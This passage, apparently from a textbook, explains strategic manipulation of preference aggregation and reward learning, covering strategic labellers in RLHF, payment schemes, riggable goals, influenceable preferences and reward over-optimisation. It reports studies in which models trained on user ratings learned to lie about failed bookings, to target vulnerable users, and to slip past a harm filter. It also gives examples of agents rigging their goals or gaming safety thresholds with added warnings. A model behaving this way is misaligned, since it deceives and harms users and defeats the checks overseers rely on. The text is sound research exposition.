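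A strategyproof rule for thresholds can still be unfair, because it can let the most demanding person decide every time. If the residents want minimum temperatures of 18, 19 and 21 °C and the controller adopts the highest, the person who wants 21 °C has no reason to lie. The other two can't gain by lying either, because they could only push the minimum further above what they want.

### Medians of several weights

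With three or more objectives, the separate medians of the weights may not add up to 1. Rescaling them can make lying profitable again.

| | Comfort | Low emissions | Saving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident's ideal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second resident's ideal | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Third resident's ideal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Medians | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Medians, rescaled | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
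| Rescaled, if the first resident reports 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The lie lowers the median for emissions to 0.2, and rescaling then raises the other two weights. The resulting weights are further from the first resident's ideal on money but closer overall, since the gaps on the three weights add up to 0.37 instead of 0.45.

### Strategic labellers in chatbot training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem when a developer trains one model on comparisons from several people, called labellers. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that labellers care about the final model, not the accuracy of the estimated rewards.

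In the simplest example, one labeller cares only about the first of two features and the other only about the second. Response A scores (0.5, 0.5) on the features and response B scores (0.75, 0). The algorithm picks the response with the higher total reward.

| | First labeller's value | Second labeller's value | Honest total | First labeller's false report | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
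| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first labeller falsely claims to dislike the second feature as strongly as they like the first. The algorithm then picks B, and the labeller's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie also works against an existing method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose most labellers want a response that scores highly on a feature they like. A second response scores almost nothing on that feature, very slightly better than the first on something the liar wants, and very highly on a third feature that nobody cares about. If the liar claims to care intensely about the third feature, the algorithm picks the second response, and the group loses almost everything while the liar gains a tiny amount.

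Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with k labellers, the total reward of any strategyproof algorithm is in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible total, however many comparisons it has. The proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose one labeller, the dictator, decides the outcome. The dictator likes one response best and another almost as much, while everyone else likes the second response best and the first least. The dictator's choice gives a total reward of about 1, while the other response would give about k. Picking the dictator at random does not improve the bound.

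Their remedy, the pessimistic median, restricts the problem to avoid this result. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights separately from that person's comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that fit those comparisons reasonably well.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights in these ranges.
4. Choose the policy whose worst result across these medians is best.

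If the algorithm knew the weights each labeller chose to report, honesty would be optimal. But it has to estimate those weights from comparisons, and the estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover all the policies that a lie might lead to. Halving the gain takes four times as many comparisons from each labeller. The bound on the loss of total reward also contains a term that grows with k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers. If k doubles, each labeller has to make four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant.

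The method's main assumption limits its use more than these drawbacks do. The average feature scores that policies can achieve must fill a box, so that each feature can be set to any level in its range without affecting the others. If the features were comfort and low emissions, a box containing Comfort at (10, 0) and Green at (0, 10) would also contain (10, 10), and the house would have no trade-off to settle. The guarantee therefore suits disagreements about direction, such as whether answers should be more or less formal, but not a conflict between comfort and emissions.

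The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose six labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and four give it a weight of 5. The weights add up to 14 in favour of the feature, but the median is −1, so the model avoids it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best total reward as the group grows, but the proof relies on the median and mean of the weights agreeing in a large group, which they don't when preferences are this lopsided.

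### Charging people for their influence

Payments can discourage lying while still taking strong preferences into account. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider maximises the sum of everyone's average reward, minus a penalty for drift from the starting model.

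Without payments, almost every group can gain by lying. If a group's true scores are all positive but not all equal, it can report zero for its least favourite response. The trained model then produces that response less often.

Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool from auction theory. Each group pays for the loss that its participation causes to the rest:

payment = (others' best total without this group) − (others' total with this group)

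The others' totals include the drift penalty. Suppose a department of six people wants formal answers and a department of four wants funny ones. Each person values the preferred style at 1 and the other at 0, and drift costs nothing. The model gives formal answers, since 6 is more than 4. The larger department pays 4, the amount the smaller one would have gained if the larger one were absent, and keeps a net benefit of 2. If the smaller department claims to have seven people, it gets funny answers worth 4 to its real members but pays 6, a net loss of 2. It would have had a net benefit of 0 if it had reported its true size.

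For the usual drift penalties, any other truthful scheme can differ from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. If errors make the scores the provider uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its reward model.

Calculating the exact payments requires an extra training run for each group, to find out what the others would have achieved without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less training. The provider can reuse intermediate versions of the main model, which takes no extra training but loses the strict guarantee of truthfulness. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can result in the provider having to pay a group.

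The scheme was tested on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In the first task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the second, the groups wanted different qualities in a summary. A group could exaggerate its size or its disagreement with the other group. It gained from either lie when there were no payments, but did best by reporting honestly when payments were included. To reduce the training needed, the provider chose from a limited set of merged models, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests the method at full scale.

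The method requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it does not cover a rule that protects the worst-off group. It also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to every group, which is hard to defend when the rewards represent moral values. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

### Choosing when to ask

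Even when people answer honestly, a system can steer the objective they give it if their answers vary with the circumstances. Suppose the household gives comfort a weight of 0.8 when asked on a freezing evening and 0.4 on a mild one. With the dial, the best policy for a weight of 0.8 earns a weighted sum of 8, while the best for 0.4 earns 6.7. A controller that chooses when to ask, and keeps the weight it is given, will earn more by waiting for a freezing evening.

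*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximising it, and defines two properties of the learning process. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. It is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function, meaning the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions.

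In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's reward is easier to earn, with 10 points available compared with 1 for the doctor.

| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent, with banker and doctor equally likely for each parent | Can change the answer, but not its chances | Influenceable but not riggable |
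| Mother always says banker, father always says doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last row, the child will ask the mother even if doing so loses it 1 point under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. An agent that can rig its goal may therefore choose an action that lowers its score under every reward function it might adopt.

A process that nobody can rig may still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the point if its opponent wins instead. Either way, the reward has a one-half chance of favouring white, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

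### Goals that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual defence, in which the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. For the house, that reward function could use the weight the household would give if asked on a timetable set before installation. The controller could still ask at other times, but it would treat the answers only as evidence of what the household would have said on schedule.

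The experiment compared the two kinds of agent in a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the correct career. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Return it expected | Return by the mother's standard | Return of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
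| Both say doctor | Took the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wasted steps on a question whose answer it already knew, because only asking could set its goal. In the second row, it avoided the question because an agent that had not asked gave each career a weight of one half, and half the banker's reward was more than the doctor's full reward. A system that follows a default whenever its user is away could have a similar incentive to avoid asking about dilemmas.

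This defence makes the learning process less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, so designers have to settle the rules in advance. Designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to work out what would have happened. A simpler precaution is to finish learning the weights before optimising the weighted objective, as many elicitation methods do, but the objective then can't reflect later changes in what people want.

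### Preferences that the system can change

In the careers example, the parents' answers are fixed before the child asks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) covers systems that can change what a person wants. It extends the standard reinforcement learning model by making the person's reward function part of the state, which can change over time.

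In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores being shown the theories at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the theories at every step brings the total to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

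Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. A short horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob but can encourage clickbait, which gets an immediate response but later reduces trust in the system. A longer horizon lets the system take that loss of trust into account but also gives it time for slower kinds of influence.

The alternative is to decide whose judgement counts when a person's views change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding this and find a flaw in each.

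| Standard for judging the system | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards changing the person to be easier to please |
| The person's view at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's view at the start | Can lock the person into it |
| The views the person would have had without the system | Cannot help the person improve on those views, and can still encourage unwanted influence |
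| The view at each moment, if the system leaves the development of views unchanged | May leave little to do except nothing |
| The view at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Allows manipulation that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
| One view chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All the views the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

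A household that states its weights once is like the third row, and one that keeps revising them is like the first. An assistant that serves a user's fixed initial view can still influence what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry, which would change what he wants.

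The last standard sets a minimum threshold for each view the person might come to hold. It protects Bob, but only by forbidding the system to do anything. Carroll and colleagues do not expect a perfect definition, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds such strategies in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model and trained it towards the well-rated ones and away from the badly rated ones.

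Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful that they would enjoy at first, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The same pattern appeared with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

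In these tests, every user gave exploitable ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried a setting modelled on therapy, where most users rewarded good advice but a few rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The model received a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, it learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while still advising everyone else properly.

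This selectivity makes the harm hard to find. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Averages over all users hide harm to a few people.

Two defences had limited success:

- **More safety training.** Mixing in safety data had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could mislead developers into thinking that the problem was solved.
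- **Filtering.** A second language model removed conversations it judged harmful before they could be used for training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, it stopped the model from lying about success but led it to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and some of their reactions were deliberately unrealistic. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could teach models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions. A GPT-4o update that OpenAI released several months later and then withdrew provides evidence from a deployed system. But the reward based on users' ratings was only one of several changes in that update, and the update flattered users in general, which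 is a milder problem than the selective targeting in the simulations.

Paid raters offer some protection against gaming, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can then exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. But the model also can't learn what an individual user wants, and learning this is the purpose of personal elicitation.

### Meeting a threshold without serving the value

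One of the filters gave each conversation a harm score from 1 to 5 and removed those that scored above 2. A model can stay below this threshold by finding harms that the score misses.

Thresholds for moral objectives have the same weakness. Safe RLHF and later methods, such as the one in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, apply limits to learned scores, whether or not those scores match what people value.

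An agent with another objective to maximise will also look for the way to meet the threshold that reduces that objective least. Suppose a chatbot's safety score is the sum of points for safer advice and points for adding warnings. Each point from safer advice reduces helpfulness by 1 point, and each point from warnings reduces it by 0.2. If the threshold is 6, meeting it through safer advice alone would reduce helpfulness by 6 points, while warnings alone would reduce it by 1.2. The chatbot therefore adds warnings and leaves its advice unchanged. Giving safety strict priority over helpfulness doesn't change this, because both solutions meet the threshold and adding warnings preserves more helpfulness.

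A stricter threshold only adds more warnings. The defence against gaming is a better measure, such as a separate minimum for the advice itself, but designing one requires finding out what the old measure missed.

### Why a cap can still help

An agent's indifference to gains beyond a threshold is a drawback when the measure is sound, as with the delivery robot's injuries, but it can be an advantage when the measure is flawed, because improving the score further may do harm.

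Researchers call this problem over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the typical pattern, in which training keeps raising the learned reward while people's real satisfaction rises at first and then often falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as a central concern in training on human feedback. In a common example, a reward model has learned to favour longer answers, so the chatbot writes longer and longer ones.

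Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised against those and checked the results with the gold model. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Suppose a learned score of x corresponds to a true value of x − x²/20, and training can push the score as high as 20.

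| Where the reward stops rising | True value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 16 | 3.2 |
| No cap | 0 |

The best cap is 10. A cap of 16 is no better than one of 4, although it requires a much higher score. If the cap is also a minimum that the agent must reach, a cautious user who sets it too high forces the agent past the point where the measure is useful.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) developed a method based on this idea. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model:

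1. Train a model to maximise the learned reward, with no penalty for drift.
2. Compare its scores during training with those of a gold model, and find the point where the gold score stops improving.
3. Train a new model to reach that learned score while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

The third step uses a changing multiplier, as in other constrained methods. Once the model reaches the target, extra reward brings no benefit and the goal becomes staying close to the starting model. Thresholded lexicographic ordering gives less protection against over-optimisation because its last objective has no cap.

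The right cap is hard to find because the developer needs a trustworthy judge to identify it, and if such a judge were easy to consult, nobody would need the learned reward. The right level can also change with the model or the task, so the developer has to check it again when either changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished system with human judgements not used in training, adversarial prompts and other safety tests.

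Using several reward models is another defence. If their errors differ, an answer that one model overrates is less likely to be overrated by all of them. This multiplies the compute needed for training, and it does not help with shared errors, such as a preference for longer answers that comes from the raters. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists this approach among several attempted remedies and describes the problem as far from solved.

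Even a cap that matches people's judgements perfectly can be in the wrong place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) notes that its experiments leave out a second source of error, labellers choosing answers that only appear to match what they intend. For example, a household that judges its controller by the hall thermostat may approve of every reading while the bedrooms stay cold.
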